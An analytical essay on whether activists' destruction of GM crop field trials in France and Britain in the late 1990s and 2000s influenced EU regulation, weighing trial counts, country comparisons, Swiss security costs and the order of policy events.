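# Did direct action against genetically modified crops shape their regulation?

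## Genetically modified crops, European approval and the destruction of trials

A genetically modified (GM) crop is one whose DNA scientists have changed by genetic engineering, usually by adding a gene from another organism. American farmers began planting GM crops on a large scale in 1996, and the European Union (EU) began to approve them at about the same time. But from late 1998 until 2004 the EU approved no new GM crops. It also tightened its law, and most European farmers have never grown GM crops. In those same years, activists in France, Britain and a few other countries uprooted or cut down GM plants, mostly in small experimental plots and sometimes in commercial fields. How far their actions caused the change in EU policy is an open question.

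### Two traits

The GM crops sold to date mainly carry one or both of two traits, resistance to insects and tolerance of a weedkiller (Moschini and Perry, 2026, *Genetically Engineered Crops and Pesticides*). BEEP's *Genetically Modified Crops*, a teaching resource from the University of Bristol, describes how each works. An insect-resistant crop makes an insecticide in its own cells, using a gene from *Bacillus thuringiensis* (Bt), a bacterium that produces proteins poisonous to certain insects. In maize the target is the corn borer, a caterpillar that tunnels into the stalk. A herbicide-tolerant crop contains a gene that lets it survive a particular weedkiller, so a farmer can spray the whole field and kill only the weeds.

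One plant can carry both traits. Bt-176 maize, from the Swiss company Ciba-Geigy (later part of Novartis), had two copies of a Bt gene and a bacterial gene for tolerance of the herbicide glufosinate, according to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 23 January 1997* (1997). It also had a gene, inactive in the plant, for resistance to the antibiotic ampicillin. MON810, from the American company Monsanto, has a Bt gene but no herbicide tolerance. For many years it was the only GM crop that EU farmers grew on any scale.

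Both traits benefit farmers without changing food in ways shoppers would notice. In *Public Acceptance of Plant Biotechnology and GM Crops*, Lucht (2015), writing from a Swiss industry association, links this to consumers' failure to see any benefit in the technology.

### Trials, farming and imports

A field trial is an authorised outdoor experiment with a crop that is not for sale. In a statement reproduced in innovations-report's *Four public research organisation chiefs condemn the destruction of GMO crops*, the heads of four French public research bodies say that such trials, which follow work in greenhouses and with mathematical models, are used to learn about the plant's biology, check the quality of varieties and identify environmental risks. Commercial growing begins when a company may sell seed and farmers may sow it as an ordinary crop.

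EU approvals distinguish between importing a GM crop and growing it. GM soya beans, for example, can be shipped to a European mill, crushed and used in animal feed without anyone in Europe planting them. *Decision to allow GMO products to be marketed*, a notice from CORDIS, the EU's research information service, lists four crops that a committee of member states endorsed together. Two of them, a herbicide-tolerant rape and a Novartis maize, could enter the EU only for processing. Farmers could use the other two, both maize, like any other maize.

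Lucht's figures for 2014 show that Europe grew very few GM crops but imported large amounts of GM feed. European farmers planted 143,000 hectares of GM crops that year, mostly in Spain, which was less than a tenth of one percent of the 181.5 million hectares planted worldwide. Yet the EU was importing about 30 million tonnes of soya a year for feed, and suppliers certified less than 15 percent of it as free of GM material. In the United States, *Adoption of Genetically Engineered Crops in the United States*, from the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), puts the GM share of maize, upland cotton and soya at more than 90 percent. A general European aversion to the technology would not be enough to explain both the near absence of GM crops from European fields and the large trade in GM feed.

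### The approval procedure of 1990

The law in force when the conflict began was the Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 90/220/EEC* (1990). The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Directive 2001/18/EC* (2001) replaced it in October 2002. The Council consists of ministers from the member governments, and the Commission is the EU's executive. The 1990 directive had separate procedures for trials and marketing, with different decision-makers for each.

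Each country decided whether to allow trials on its own territory. A company or research institute applied to the national authority, which had 90 days to accept or refuse, not counting time spent on public consultation or waiting for more information. The authority sent a summary of the application to the Commission, which passed it on to the other member states. They had 30 days to comment but no vote. Governments could consult the public if they thought it appropriate. Applicants could ask the authority to keep commercially sensitive details confidential, but the location of a trial was always public.

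Marketing was a joint decision, because a crop with approval could go on sale in every member state. The steps were these:

1. The company sent a dossier to the authority of one member state, the one where it meant to sell the crop first. The dossier covered the inserted genes, the risks, the results of earlier trials and the proposed label. The authority had 90 days to reject it or to forward it to the Commission with a favourable opinion.
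2. The Commission circulated the dossier, and the other states had 60 days to object, with reasons. If none did, the first state gave its consent and the crop was legal throughout the Community.
3. If a state objected and the authorities could not settle the matter among themselves, the Commission drafted a decision and put it to a committee of member-state representatives. The committee voted by qualified majority, a system of weighted votes in which a bare majority is not enough. If it approved the draft, the Commission adopted it.
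4. If the committee rejected the draft, or could not muster a qualified majority for an opinion, the Commission sent a proposal to the Council, which also needed a qualified majority to act.
5. If three months passed without a Council decision, the Commission adopted its own proposal.

Bt-176 went through all five stages. Ciba-Geigy applied in France, where the authority supported the application, but other states objected. The Commission consulted the committee in March 1996, and it gave no opinion. The Council did not act within its three months. The Commission asked three scientific committees whether they saw any reason to change the decision, and adopted it in January 1997. Monsanto also applied in France for MON810, and other states objected, but this time the committee voted in favour, as the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 22 April 1998* (1998) records, so the application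 did not go to the Council.

Tiberghien and Papic (2006), in *Crisis of Democratic Governance and Centrifugal Forces in the EU*, call this procedure "considerably complicated and confusing". A blocking minority, meaning a group of states with enough votes to prevent a qualified majority, could delay an approval for months. It could not formally stop one, because in the last step a deadlocked Council handed the decision back to the Commission. If approvals nevertheless stopped, the votes of a few reluctant governments cannot be the whole reason. Either dossiers stopped reaching the Commission or the Commission did not use its power to decide.

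Member states could not generally ban an approved crop, but a safeguard clause let a state provisionally suspend the crop's use or sale within its territory if the state had "justifiable reasons" to see a risk to health or the environment. A decision on the suspension was due within three months, through the same committee and Council procedure.

The directive's preamble linked the two procedures by ruling out the marketing of a GM crop without satisfactory field tests in the kinds of environment where farmers would grow it. Activists who destroyed a trial were therefore interfering with evidence that a company might need later. But the operative text also accepted an equivalent risk analysis in place of a European trial consent, and companies had to submit results from releases both inside and outside the Community. A company that lost a plot in Norfolk could still gather data elsewhere,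 at extra expense.

### Who destroyed crops, and what they wanted

In France the early actions came mainly from the Confédération paysanne, a left-wing union of small farmers and a rival of the much larger FNSEA, which supported GM crops. *Tactics, Traditions, and Opportunities* (Doherty and Hayes 2012), which compares the French and British campaigns using interviews, activist newsletters and press reports, dates the first French action to June 1997. The union objected not only to health and environmental risks but also to patents, industrial agriculture and the power of transnational companies over farmers. In 2003 activists launched the Faucheurs volontaires ("volunteer reapers"), a national campaign with a charter of non-violence that some 7,000 people eventually joined. They acted mostly in the open, under their own names, and accepted arrest. They wanted more state regulation and did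 not oppose public research on GM plants as long as it stayed in the laboratory. René Riesel, who had helped lead the early actions, broke with this approach; he distrusted the state and favoured covert action at night. *Diffusion einer radikalen Protestmethode* (2012) follows the spread of the open method to Spain and Germany, where actions were not always as large as in France. *Allemagne* (Noisette 2005) reports that when a German group launched its campaign near Berlin in July 2005, participants pulled up only a few ears of maize.

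No farmers' union played that role in Britain. Small local groups loosely linked to Earth First!, whose members had spent the previous years obstructing road building, carried out most of the destruction there. They acted covertly at night and saw their actions as attacks on capitalism and the state rather than appeals to them. Participants in genetiX snowball, a campaign that started in July 1998, pulled up plants in public and invited arrest so that they could contest government policy in court. They called for a five-year moratorium on GM crops. Some in Earth First! thought this approach conceded the government's right to decide at all. Greenpeace UK mostly lobbied, and destroyed a crop openly only once, at Lyng in Norfolk in 1999. Activists also destroyed crops elsewhere in Europe, on a smaller scale. Times Higher Education's *Destruction of experimental GMO field trials is unacceptable,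 says Busquin* (2002) described the destruction of a GM oilseed rape trial at Alost in Belgium as one of a recent series of attacks across Europe. Researchers in Italy have lost trials much more recently, according to *How to eat an idea*, a plant scientist's essay on bringing laboratory results into use.

### What there is to explain

Scholars of protest have given the activists a good deal of credit. Doherty and Hayes call the British and French campaigns successful "by any yardstick", and *Diffusion einer radikalen Protestmethode* assigns open field destruction a decisive part in the reform of French biotechnology policy. Tiberghien and Papic describe the EU's turn in the late 1990s more broadly, as happening amid mobilisation by campaign groups, public concern and political uncertainty. These accounts are compatible, which is part of the difficulty in judging the campaigns' influence,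 because a campaign's aims can be met without the campaign having caused the change.

"The outcome" is also several outcomes, which different people decided:

- **EU law.** The Commission proposes it, and ministers and the European Parliament adopt it, a long way from any trial plot.
- **National bans.** Single governments impose them under the safeguard clause. Austria, Italy and Luxembourg did so against GM maize soon after the approval of Bt-176, and the Commission drafted decisions that would have made them back down, as CORDIS's *Commission proposes to repeal national bans on GMO maize* relates.
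- **The number of trials.** It depends on how many companies and institutes apply and how many applications the national authority accepts. Destruction bears on this directly.
- **Public attitudes.** These are a result in their own right and also a possible cause of everything else on the list.
- **The location of research.** Managers and laboratory directors choose it, and they weigh markets, taxes and talent along with the safety of their plots.

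Direct action may have affected field trials, EU law and ministers' attention differently. Activists might have driven trials out of a country without changing EU law. They might also have brought the subject to a minister's attention even if every trial they attacked was replanted.

There are at least six ways in which destroying crops could have made a difference, and each should have left some trace.

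| Route | How it would work | Trace to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Lost plants, fences and guards make trials dearer | Applications fall where attacks are frequent; budgets show the expense |
| Attention | Ruined fields and arrests bring reporters to a technical subject | Coverage rises after actions, not before them |
| Opinion | People who follow the story turn against GM crops | Survey answers shift after actions, most of all where coverage was heavy |
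| Fear in firms | Managers expect more attacks, or damage to a brand, and withdraw | Withdrawals follow attacks more closely than they follow sales prospects or new rules |
| Court cases | Defendants use the courtroom to put the policy itself in question | Judges, juries or ministers respond to the argument |
| Backlash | Sympathisers recoil and governments side with the researchers | Support for the whole movement drops; penalties rise |

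Backlash works against the activists' aims and can operate alongside the other routes. Destroying a single trial might frighten a seed company and also alienate a sympathetic minister, so even a firm finding about one route does not establish the net effect.

### The missing comparison

Claiming that destruction caused part of this means comparing what happened in Europe with what would have happened if nobody had destroyed crops, which social scientists call the counterfactual. In the counterfactual, Europe would still have faced the other pressures of the period, including the crisis over BSE, the cattle disease that the British government acknowledged in March 1996 had probably spread to people through beef. Supermarkets would still have made their own decisions about GM ingredients, and the voting rules would have been the same.

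Estimating what would have happened without crop destruction also requires a guess about what the activists would have done instead. Besides destroying crops, Doherty and Hayes mention, activists used hunger strikes, port blockades, pressure on food retailers, consumer information and ordinary lobbying. If they had put all their time into pressing supermarkets, Europe might have turned against GM crops just as fast, but it might not have if they had stopped campaigning. Destruction could also have affected only the timing, bringing forward by a year or two a decision that governments would have taken anyway.

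Researchers could not have run an experiment to test whether direct action shaped regulation, because it would have meant arranging for people to break the law in a randomly chosen half of the countries. Even without that ethical obstacle, they would have learned little, because the member states were few, shared one body of EU law and followed each other's news, which left no unaffected group for comparison. Activists did not choose places at random either. They went where there were trials to destroy and where neighbours were likely to approve, and such places may already have been heading for stricter rules.

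The effect of direct action on public opinion is easier to study than its effect on law. Streyczek (2025), in *Disruptive Activism and Environmental Policy Support*, combined detailed records of protests by the German climate group Last Generation with large-scale survey responses, and used the timing and location of the protests to separate their effect from other influences. This method works when there are many protests and many respondents, but it cannot isolate the effect of protest on a single law such as Directive 2001/18/EC.

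The evidence of an effect on the larger outcomes has to be circumstantial. The case is stronger if a change came after the attacks, if it went further in countries with many attacks than in similar countries with few, and if decision-makers gave the attacks as a reason when they had no motive to. It is weaker if countries without destruction reached the same outcome, or if BSE, the retailers and the voting rules were together enough to produce it. Statements by the parties need particular care. Activists have good reason to claim a victory, and a company that pulls out may blame vandals rather than admit that nobody wanted its seed, or may keep quiet about vandals to avoid encouraging more of them.

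## Counts of destroyed trials and the cost of protecting them

Activists, scientists, governments and scholars of protest have all quantified the destruction of GM trials, but they counted different things, and several had a stake in the result.

### The counts

Citing an earlier study, Doherty and Hayes write that damage had been reported at 40 small trial sites in Britain by the end of 1998, and at 70 more in 1999. They also give a figure for the larger "farm-scale" trials that the government ran from 1999 to 2003. Activists claimed to have destroyed or damaged 91 of the 476 sites (19 percent) by the end of that programme.

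Sources give three different figures for the number of trials destroyed in France in the summer of 2003. The French government reported 19 of the 56 planted, or 34 percent, according to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2007), a summary of what member states told the Commission about their trials. *The GMO case in France* (Kuntz, 2014) gives 25. Marcel Kuntz is a plant biologist at the French research agency CNRS and a fierce critic of the activists. In a petition in September 2003, 1,400 scientists and researchers estimated that half of all trials had been destroyed. The figures of 19 and 25 may differ because the Commission had asked only about applications made under the new directive, and some older consents were still in force.

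Doherty and Hayes estimate that activists destroyed about half of all French trials each summer from 2004 to 2007. In 2008 activists destroyed all five of Monsanto's remaining multi-year trials.

Elsewhere the numbers are small or missing. In the Commission's survey, which covered October 2002 to October 2005, only France, Germany and the Netherlands reported any destruction. The Netherlands had two partly destroyed trials. Sweden said that all its trials had been completed. Spain, which received 89 of the 245 applications in the period, did not report any losses. Germany reported "several cases" but could not give a number, because applicants there had no legal duty to report destruction unless it affected the conditions of their permit. Discover's *Seeds of Conflict* describes wrecked German potato trials that university biology departments had run with public money and that were years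 from any commercial use.

Kuntz also compiled an inventory of attacks on public research, which he described in a 2012 journal article. ISAAA, an organisation that promotes crop biotechnology, reported in *GM Research Vandalized in Europe* (2010) that by July 2010 the inventory contained more than 70 acts of vandalism against academic or governmental experiments in Germany, Britain, France and Switzerland. Most of the experiments were field tests meant to assess the safety of GM plants. The inventory leaves out company trials and overlaps with the British and French counts, so adding it to them would not give a European total.

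All these figures have errors, some making them too low and others too high. Britain's covert actions led to very few arrests, and the earliest actions went almost unreported outside activist newsletters. No count includes the losses that companies kept quiet about. But activists could claim a whole site after flattening one corner of a field, and scientists petitioning for protection had reason to round up.

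There was no common definition of destruction either. The actions of genetiX snowball were symbolic, and one British activist told Doherty and Hayes that its participants would never have destroyed the whole crop at any site. A count of damaged sites treats such an action the same as the loss of an entire experiment.

Counts of trials and counts of damaged sites are hard to compare because they use different units. Researchers usually measure trial activity in notifications, which are applications to a national authority, and one notification can cover many fields. The European Commission's *GMO field trials in Europe and worldwide* (2008) gives an average of 5.8 sites and 3.8 years per notification. Britain had 13 notifications in 1999 and 70 damaged sites, but dividing the second figure by the first does not give the number of attacks per site.

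The counts are good enough to rank countries roughly. France lost between a third and a half of its trials each year from 2003 to 2007. Britain lost perhaps a fifth of its farm-scale sites, and an unknown share of the small ones before that. In most other member states, losses were rare or went unrecorded.

### What a loss rate of one half does to research

If activists destroy half of all trials, a researcher has to plant two on average to complete one. At the official French destruction rate for 2003, the figure is about 1.5, and at the British farm-scale rate it is about 1.2. Many experiments also need several seasons. If the risk of destruction were an independent one half each season, a three-season trial would have a one in eight chance of surviving.

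This arithmetic treats every attack as a total loss, which overstates the damage when a company loses one of six sites and still has usable data from the other five. It is more accurate for a public institute with a single plot. INRA, the French agricultural research institute, was testing virus-resistant vines at Colmar in Alsace under the supervision of a group of local stakeholders that included opponents of GM crops. In August 2010, 65 activists uprooted the trial so thoroughly that re-grafting was impossible, according to *"Interactive Technology Assessment" and Beyond*. It was the second time the experiment had been destroyed, and Kuntz reports that INRA then gave up the research.

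Destroying a field trial can mean losing data that laboratories cannot supply. Rothamsted Research, an institute north of London, had a GM wheat that gave off the alarm scent of aphids. In growth chambers it repelled aphids and attracted the wasps that prey on them. In 2012 activists campaigned to "decontaminate" the field trial of this wheat, but the trial ran for its two years. *How to eat an idea* describes the clear result, which was that the GM wheat did no better than ordinary wheat at repelling aphids or attracting wasps. Had activists destroyed the trial, the promising laboratory finding would have gone uncorrected.

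### The fall in European trials

The number of trials in the EU fell steeply in the years when activists were destroying them. In the database kept by the Commission's Joint Research Centre, trial notifications rose to 264 in 1997, fell to 56 in 2002 and recovered to 111 in 2007, partly because new member states had joined. US notifications were highest between 1998 and 2002, peaking at 1,141 in 2002, so a worldwide loss of interest in the technology cannot explain the European drop.

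Other published versions of the series differ a little. Lheureux and Menrad (2004), in *A decade of European field trials with genetically modified plants*, counted 1,687 notifications from 1991 to 2001 and a fall of 76 percent between 1998 and 2001. Their figure for 2001 is 61, compared with the Commission's 88, because they left out trials with organisms other than plants. Mitchell (2003), in *Europe sees sharp decline in GMO research*, gives a fall of 87 percent, based on an early estimate of 33 notifications for 2002.

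*The more favorable attitude of the citizens toward GMOs* (Ichim, 2020) extends the count to 2018 and finds 2,555 notifications, the 1,687 up to 2001 and 868 in the next seventeen years. The yearly average dropped from about 150 to about 50. A second collapse began in 2010 and cut notifications by 89 percent, to about 10 a year. Ichim lists vandalism among the causes but does not estimate how much it contributed. Destruction in France can have contributed little directly to this second fall, since no new French trial had started since 2007. Most of the remaining trials were in Spain, which accounted for 30 of the 41 applications submitted in the EU by May 2012, according to Farmers Weekly's *Number of GM field trials in Europe in decline*.

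The difficulty in reading the first fall is that the EU stopped approving new GM crops at almost the same time. Companies run field trials mainly to collect the data they need for approval, at the end of a development process that takes 8 to 12 years. A company has reason to run one when

p × V > C

where V is what the crop would earn once approved, p is the chance of approval, and C is the cost of getting a full set of data. Destruction raises C. The moratorium cut p to something near zero for as long as it lasted. With p that low, companies would have abandoned most of their trials even if no activist had ever entered a field.

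Lheureux and Menrad, who were among the first to analyse the fall in trials, attribute it mainly to the moratorium and also mention the public's rejection of GM crops. They do not discuss the destruction of trials. CORDIS's *EU sees marked decrease in GM crop field trials*, which reports on the study behind their article, likewise names the unclear legal situation as the main cause.

### Countries with much and little destruction

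Comparing countries can partly separate the two causes. Approval was a joint EU decision, so the moratorium lowered p in every member state at once. Destruction raised C mostly in France and Britain. If destruction caused the fall, trials should have fallen earlier and further in those two countries than elsewhere.

Tiberghien and Papic reproduce the Joint Research Centre's figures by country. The last column is incomplete, since their paper dates from May 2006.

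| Notifications | 1996 | 1997 | 1998 | 1999 | 2000 | 2001 | 2002 | 2006 | Change, 1998–2002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 91 | 72 | 70 | 64 | 34 | 17 | 3 | 16 | −96% |
| United Kingdom | 27 | 25 | 22 | 13 | 25 | 12 | 5 | 0 | −77% |
| Italy | 50 | 46 | 43 | 51 | 18 | 5 | 9 | 0 | −79% |
| Spain | 16 | 44 | 39 | 39 | 19 | 19 | 17 | 39 | −56% |
| Germany | 17 | 20 | 18 | 23 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 9 | −61% |
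| All countries | 239 | 264 | 244 | 238 | 129 | 88 | 56 | 85 | −77% |

The timing fits the moratorium better than the attacks. French notifications barely changed in the two years after the first attack, in June 1997. The larger drop, from 91 to 72, came between 1996 and 1997, and companies probably filed most of the 1997 applications before the spring sowing, and so before the first attack. Between 1999 and 2000, notifications fell by about two thirds in Italy and Germany and by about half in France and Spain, although Spain had hardly any destruction. A cause that affected all four countries in the same year is a more plausible explanation than a campaign concentrated in one of them.

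Britain is the exception. Its notifications fell from 22 to 13 in 1999, a year before the general collapse and just after the first wave of covert damage. They went back up to 25 in 2000, after a year in which activists had damaged 70 more sites. The fall is what we would expect if attacks deterred applicants, and the rise is not, but the numbers are too small to conclude much from either.

Destruction of trials could explain part of how far notifications fell. France and Britain together went from 92 notifications in 1998 to 8 in 2002, a fall of 91 percent. The other countries together went from 152 to 48, a fall of 68 percent. If French and British notifications had fallen at the same rate as the rest, there would have been about 29 in 2002. The difference of 21 is 11 percent of Europe's total fall of 188. With 2001 as the end year, the same calculation gives 4 percent.

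These percentages are crude. They could be too high, because they include the effects of everything else that was peculiar to France and Britain, such as a Green environment minister in Paris. They could also be too low, if news of the attacks deterred applicants in Germany or Belgium. They also rest on the assumption that the attacks did not contribute to the moratorium. If the attacks did help to bring it about, they would be partly responsible for the fall everywhere, and no comparison between member states could detect that effect.

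Italy's notifications fell as far as Britain's and never recovered, although Italy had no comparable campaign of destruction. *The history of GM crops in Italy* describes a de facto ban that lasted two decades and ended only when the government allowed field tests of gene-edited plants. A government opposed to trials could therefore end them without sabotage, so it is risky to draw conclusions about sabotage from any one country.

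The recovery after 2002 gives stronger evidence of an effect. By 2006 Spain was back at its 1998 level, while France, where activists were now destroying about half of all trials every summer, had less than a quarter of its former notifications. Some of this gap is an artefact, because Spain requires a new notification every year. The European Commission therefore also measured "site-years", the number of sites multiplied by the number of years. France had 1,701 site-years between 2002 and 2007, about half as many as Spain and more than three times as many as Germany. France therefore still had the second-largest trial programme in the EU, despite the heaviest losses. Spain also had farmers who already grew GM maize and were likely to buy the next variety, whereas France had few.

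France's final GM trial, a plot of poplars belonging to INRA, ended in July 2013 because the agriculture minister did not answer the institute's request to extend it, not because activists destroyed it.

### Company trials and public trials

Companies need a market and public institutes mostly do not, so a loss of commercial value should drive out companies first. The change in applicants up to 2003 fits this, although later years point the other way. Large companies submitted 65 percent of notifications between 1991 and 2001, and universities and public institutes submitted 16 percent. By 2003 the companies' share had fallen to about 35 percent, and research establishments had around half.

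Applying these shares to the yearly totals suggests that large companies submitted about 160 notifications in 1998 and about 30 in 2003, while public bodies submitted about 40 in both years. These estimates are very rough, because the earlier shares are averages over a decade and the later ones cover only notifications under the new directive. Still, if fear of destruction had been the main cause of the decline, public researchers would probably have cut back too, because French activists had been attacking them since June 1999.

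After 2003 the pattern reversed, and by 2007 large companies submitted almost 80 percent of notifications, while research establishments submitted 15 percent, or about 17 trials. The approval system was working again, at least formally, and companies returned to it. Public institutes withdrew in the same years that French activists were most destructive.

The Commission's study gives several explanations for that withdrawal: the rising cost of trials, the paperwork required by the new directive, and declining academic interest in a technology that was no longer new. It also mentions vandalism, saying that smaller organisations find it harder to absorb the losses or pay for protection, and suggests that eventually only multinationals might be able to afford trials. The study does not estimate how much each factor contributed, but the poorest applicants left first, as the cost route would predict.

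### What protection cost in Switzerland

The most careful measurement of that cost comes from Switzerland, which is outside the EU. In 2005, Swiss voters imposed a five-year moratorium on commercial GM crops but exempted research. The government then commissioned a programme on the benefits and risks of GM plants to inform the next decision. It included field trials of wheat resistant to powdery mildew, a fungal disease, at Reckenholz near Zurich and Pully near Lausanne. These trials were meant to produce public knowledge, so their value did not depend on any company's chances of approval.

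Bernauer, Tribaldos and colleagues (2011), in *Government regulation and public opposition create high additional costs for field trials*, estimated how much regulation and opposition had added to the cost of the trials. They went through the actual spending, from the first application to the removal of the fences, and picked out the items that would almost certainly not have arisen otherwise. They used this method because it was impossible to compare the trials with identical ones in a country that had neither regulation nor opposition. For every euro spent on the research itself, another 78 cents went on security, 31 cents on biosafety (keeping GM pollen and seed from spreading) and 17 cents on supervision by the authorities.

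For a trial with €1 million of research, that works out as follows:

| Item | Cost | Share of added cost |
|---|---|---|
| Research | €1,000,000 | – |
| Security | €780,000 | 62% |
| Biosafety | €310,000 | 25% |
| Regulatory supervision | €170,000 | 13% |
| Total added | €1,260,000 | 100% |
| Whole trial | €2,260,000 | – |

Under the same rules but without the threat of attack, the trial would have cost €1.48 million, so the threat raised its cost by about half. This proportion will not hold for trials of every size, because fencing and guarding a large plot costs much the same as fencing and guarding a small one. The Swiss plots were tiny, with at most 805 square metres of GM wheat at Reckenholz and 271 at Pully.

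Security's share of the cost also depends on which expenses are counted. In Bernauer and colleagues' itemised list, security accounts for €1.384 million of €2.367 million, or 58 percent. The list leaves out the €329,000 that the federal environment office estimates it spent on the research programme. Including that amount lowers security's share to 51 percent.

Most of the security money was spent in response to a single attack. The Reckenholz trial began in spring 2008 with one fence, video cameras, and a guard at night and on weekends. In June, activists damaged a large part of the trial. The organisers then put up a double fence with a motion sensor and kept a guard and a dog on the site around the clock during the growing season. They gave the Pully trial the same protection. The government added €1.46 million to the budget to pay for this. Two minor attacks at Pully, in 2009 and 2010,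 did not harm the plants.

Setting up the damaged experiment again would have cost about €183,000, which Bernauer and colleagues did not include in their ratios. Security over the whole project cost more than seven times as much. The number of plots that activists destroyed is therefore not enough to estimate what the destruction cost researchers. One successful attack can make every later trial in the country more expensive, including trials that are never attacked.

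Regulation also added to the expense. Growing the seed in a greenhouse, as the authorities required, cost around €100,000, while growing it in a field without restrictions would have cost no more than €3,700. Bernauer and colleagues warn that security and regulatory costs are hard to separate. Swiss law requires the authorities to publish the exact location of a trial, which makes it easier to attack and so more expensive to guard, and some of the biosafety rules exist because of public concern. They found no comparable data for other countries, so the 78-cent figure applies to one research programme on two sites. A French company with dozens of plots in open farmland would have faced different costs.

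### Who paid, and where the trials went

Bernauer and colleagues thought further Swiss trials were unlikely unless costs fell substantially. They proposed a permanent protected site open to all publicly funded research groups. Fences and electronic surveillance would initially cost €730,000 to €1.46 million, but spread over many years and experiments, this would be cheaper than paying guards for each trial.

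Switzerland set up a protected site in the canton of Zurich, where researchers can test GM and gene-edited plants safe from intruders. *How to eat an idea* credits the site with letting Swiss scientists evaluate their plants faster than colleagues in France or Germany, who have no equivalent and face strong restrictions on trials. Destruction can make field trials too expensive for researchers, but the Swiss case shows that a government that wants the research can pay to protect it. Where trials ended permanently, the government had usually lost interest in them or had never had much.

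Researchers can also move trials abroad. Rothamsted has hosted trials of gene-edited camelina, an oilseed plant, for French colleagues, and has run its own GM camelina trials in Canada and the United States. When a trial moves, it drops out of the original country's statistics, but the research continues. A fall in national notifications therefore overstates how much research was lost, though it is a fair measure of how much moved abroad.

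It is harder to count the trials that were never proposed. *How to eat an idea*, an essay by a plant scientist who saw vandalism at Rothamsted in the late 1990s, suggests that fear of vandalism, combined with a general aversion to risk, has probably held back many discoveries. But the essay also gives other explanations for the scarcity of field trials: research grants that run for only three or four years, laboratory work on species that no farmer grows, and a British approval process that includes a 48-day public consultation. The European Commission also reported that worries about "malicious destruction" were discouraging countries from planting GM crops, according to Environment Daily's *New EU rules fail to halt fall in GM research* (2004).

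### One rule that destruction did change

Officials have said outright that they adapted to the attacks in one small matter, the publication of trial locations. In March 2001, a Paris court ordered the French agriculture ministry to name the municipalities that had hosted trials the year before, and regular publication followed. Kuntz holds that this allowed activists to destroy trials year after year. Companies likewise complained to the European Commission about the release of exact locations, and said that the loss of trials was harming biosafety research. Although the activists had wanted tighter control of GM crops, the attacks led to less public information about them. The Commission's *Second Report from the Commission to the Council and the European Parliament* (2007) records that most member states came to publish only the municipality, to make destruction less likely.

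By 1999, when environment ministers declared that they would hold up new approvals, activists had ruined some of Europe's GM trials and made others more expensive, but they had not yet made the research too expensive to continue. Applicants submitted 238 trial notifications that year, only 10 percent fewer than at the peak two years earlier. Ministers were therefore not simply recognising that the research was over. If destruction helped to bring about the moratorium, it must have worked in some other way, perhaps through the attention it attracted or through what ministers thought it revealed about their voters.

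## The order of events in European rule-making, 1996 to 2003

If crop destruction changed European policy, the policy should have changed after the destruction began. French activists destroyed their first trial on 17 June 1997, and the British campaign reached a large scale in 1998. Activists had wrecked a few plots in Germany and the Netherlands earlier in the decade, but no lasting campaign followed. Comparing dates can rule out a cause but can't establish one, because there were also many food scares, court rulings and supermarket announcements in the years after 1997.

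### Before the first French attack

On 20 March 1996 Britain's health secretary told Parliament that BSE was the most likely cause of a new and fatal brain disease in people. Within a week the EU had banned exports of British beef. Ministers had told the public for years that the beef was safe, so the announcement discredited official assurances about food, and every GM approval depended on such an assurance.

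The first cargoes of GM soya arrived from the United States that autumn, mixed with ordinary soya. Kuntz recalls that on 1 November the French newspaper *Libération* ran the front-page headline "Alerte au soja fou" ("Beware of mad soya"). He gives two further reasons why French politicians were slow to defend the technology. One was that haemophiliacs had received blood products known to be contaminated with HIV in the 1980s, for which a former prime minister and two other ministers eventually stood trial. The other was that the main farmers' union, the FNSEA, wanted to win back public trust after BSE and had little interest in promoting another novelty.

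The Commission announced its approval of Bt-176 maize on 18 December 1996 (the formal decision is dated 23 January 1997), despite opposition from Austria, Britain, Denmark and Sweden. Austria, Italy and Luxembourg promptly banned the maize. In April 1997 the EU's scientific committees found no justification for the Austrian and Luxembourg bans, but the Council would not vote to lift them, according to Tiberghien and Papic. In September the Commission was still asking all three governments to lift their bans.

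France even turned against an application it had itself sponsored. Its risk-assessment commission had given a favourable opinion, but on 12 February 1997 Prime Minister Alain Juppé refused to let French farmers grow the maize. The commission's chairman, the geneticist Axel Kahn, resigned the next day. Kuntz attributes the reversal to the environment minister, Corinne Lepage, a known opponent of GM crops.

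Four governments had therefore opposed a newly approved crop at least four months before anyone destroyed a crop trial in France. Bernauer's *Genes, Trade, and Regulation* (2003), a study of why Europe and America regulated GM crops differently, notes that most analysts place the turning point of the controversy in 1996 and 1997. If they are right, the French and British campaigns started after European politics had begun to shift against GM crops.

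The order of events also limits what BSE can explain. In 1997 the EU adopted a law on "novel foods", which include GM food. In its later defence before the World Trade Organization (WTO), the European Communities (2004), as the EU was called in trade law, linked this law to a wider debate on food safety that included "mad cow" disease. But the Commission had proposed the law in 1992, four years before the British announcement, so BSE did not start the process, though it may have influenced the final text.

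### The end of approvals in 1998

French policy initially became more permissive after the first attack. On 27 November 1997, a new left-wing coalition that included the Greens authorised the growing of GM maize. It kept a moratorium on rapeseed and beet, saying that they might spread in the environment. Both crops can cross with wild relatives in Europe, whereas maize has none there, so the moratorium was not necessarily a response to activists' destruction of a rapeseed trial in June. French farmers grew about 1,500 hectares of GM maize in 1998.

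The EU also kept approving crops. It cleared MON810 in April 1998, ten months after the first French attack. On 4 May it published a proposal to replace the 1990 directive with a stricter one. The European Communities gave technical reasons: national authorities disagreed about what a risk assessment should cover, the directive had no common criteria, and nobody had to monitor a crop once it was on sale. Several governments had also said they could not vote for further approvals until the EU dealt with these gaps. The proposal must have been in preparation for months, so the attacks of the 1998 growing season came too late to prompt it.

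Approvals then stopped. BioCentury's *Timeline lengthens for GM approvals* (1999) puts the last approval of a GM crop in April 1998, while the American complaint to the WTO dated the moratorium from October. The opponents' main success that autumn was in court. On 25 September, France's highest administrative court suspended the marketing of Bt-176 maize after an appeal by Greenpeace, which argued that the crop's antibiotic-resistance gene had not been properly assessed. The Commission was still resisting national restrictions, and on 7 October it opened proceedings against France over the moratorium on rapeseed.

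In December the environment ministers agreed to apply parts of the proposed new rules, especially those on risk assessment, before they became law, CORDIS reported. The destruction in Britain could have contributed to this decision, but it had been happening on a large scale for only one season, and Britain was not among the countries holding up approvals.

### Pusztai and the supermarkets

British newspapers covered GM food most heavily in early 1999, when there was little in the fields for activists to destroy. In August 1998 Árpád Pusztai, a biochemist at the Rowett Research Institute in Aberdeen, had said on television that rats fed on GM potatoes grew poorly and showed weakened immune responses. The institute suspended him within days. In February 1999 a group of scientists publicly supported him, and newspapers covered the story heavily for weeks. The Royal Society, Britain's national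 academy of science, reviewed the experiment that spring and found it too flawed to support any conclusion about safety.

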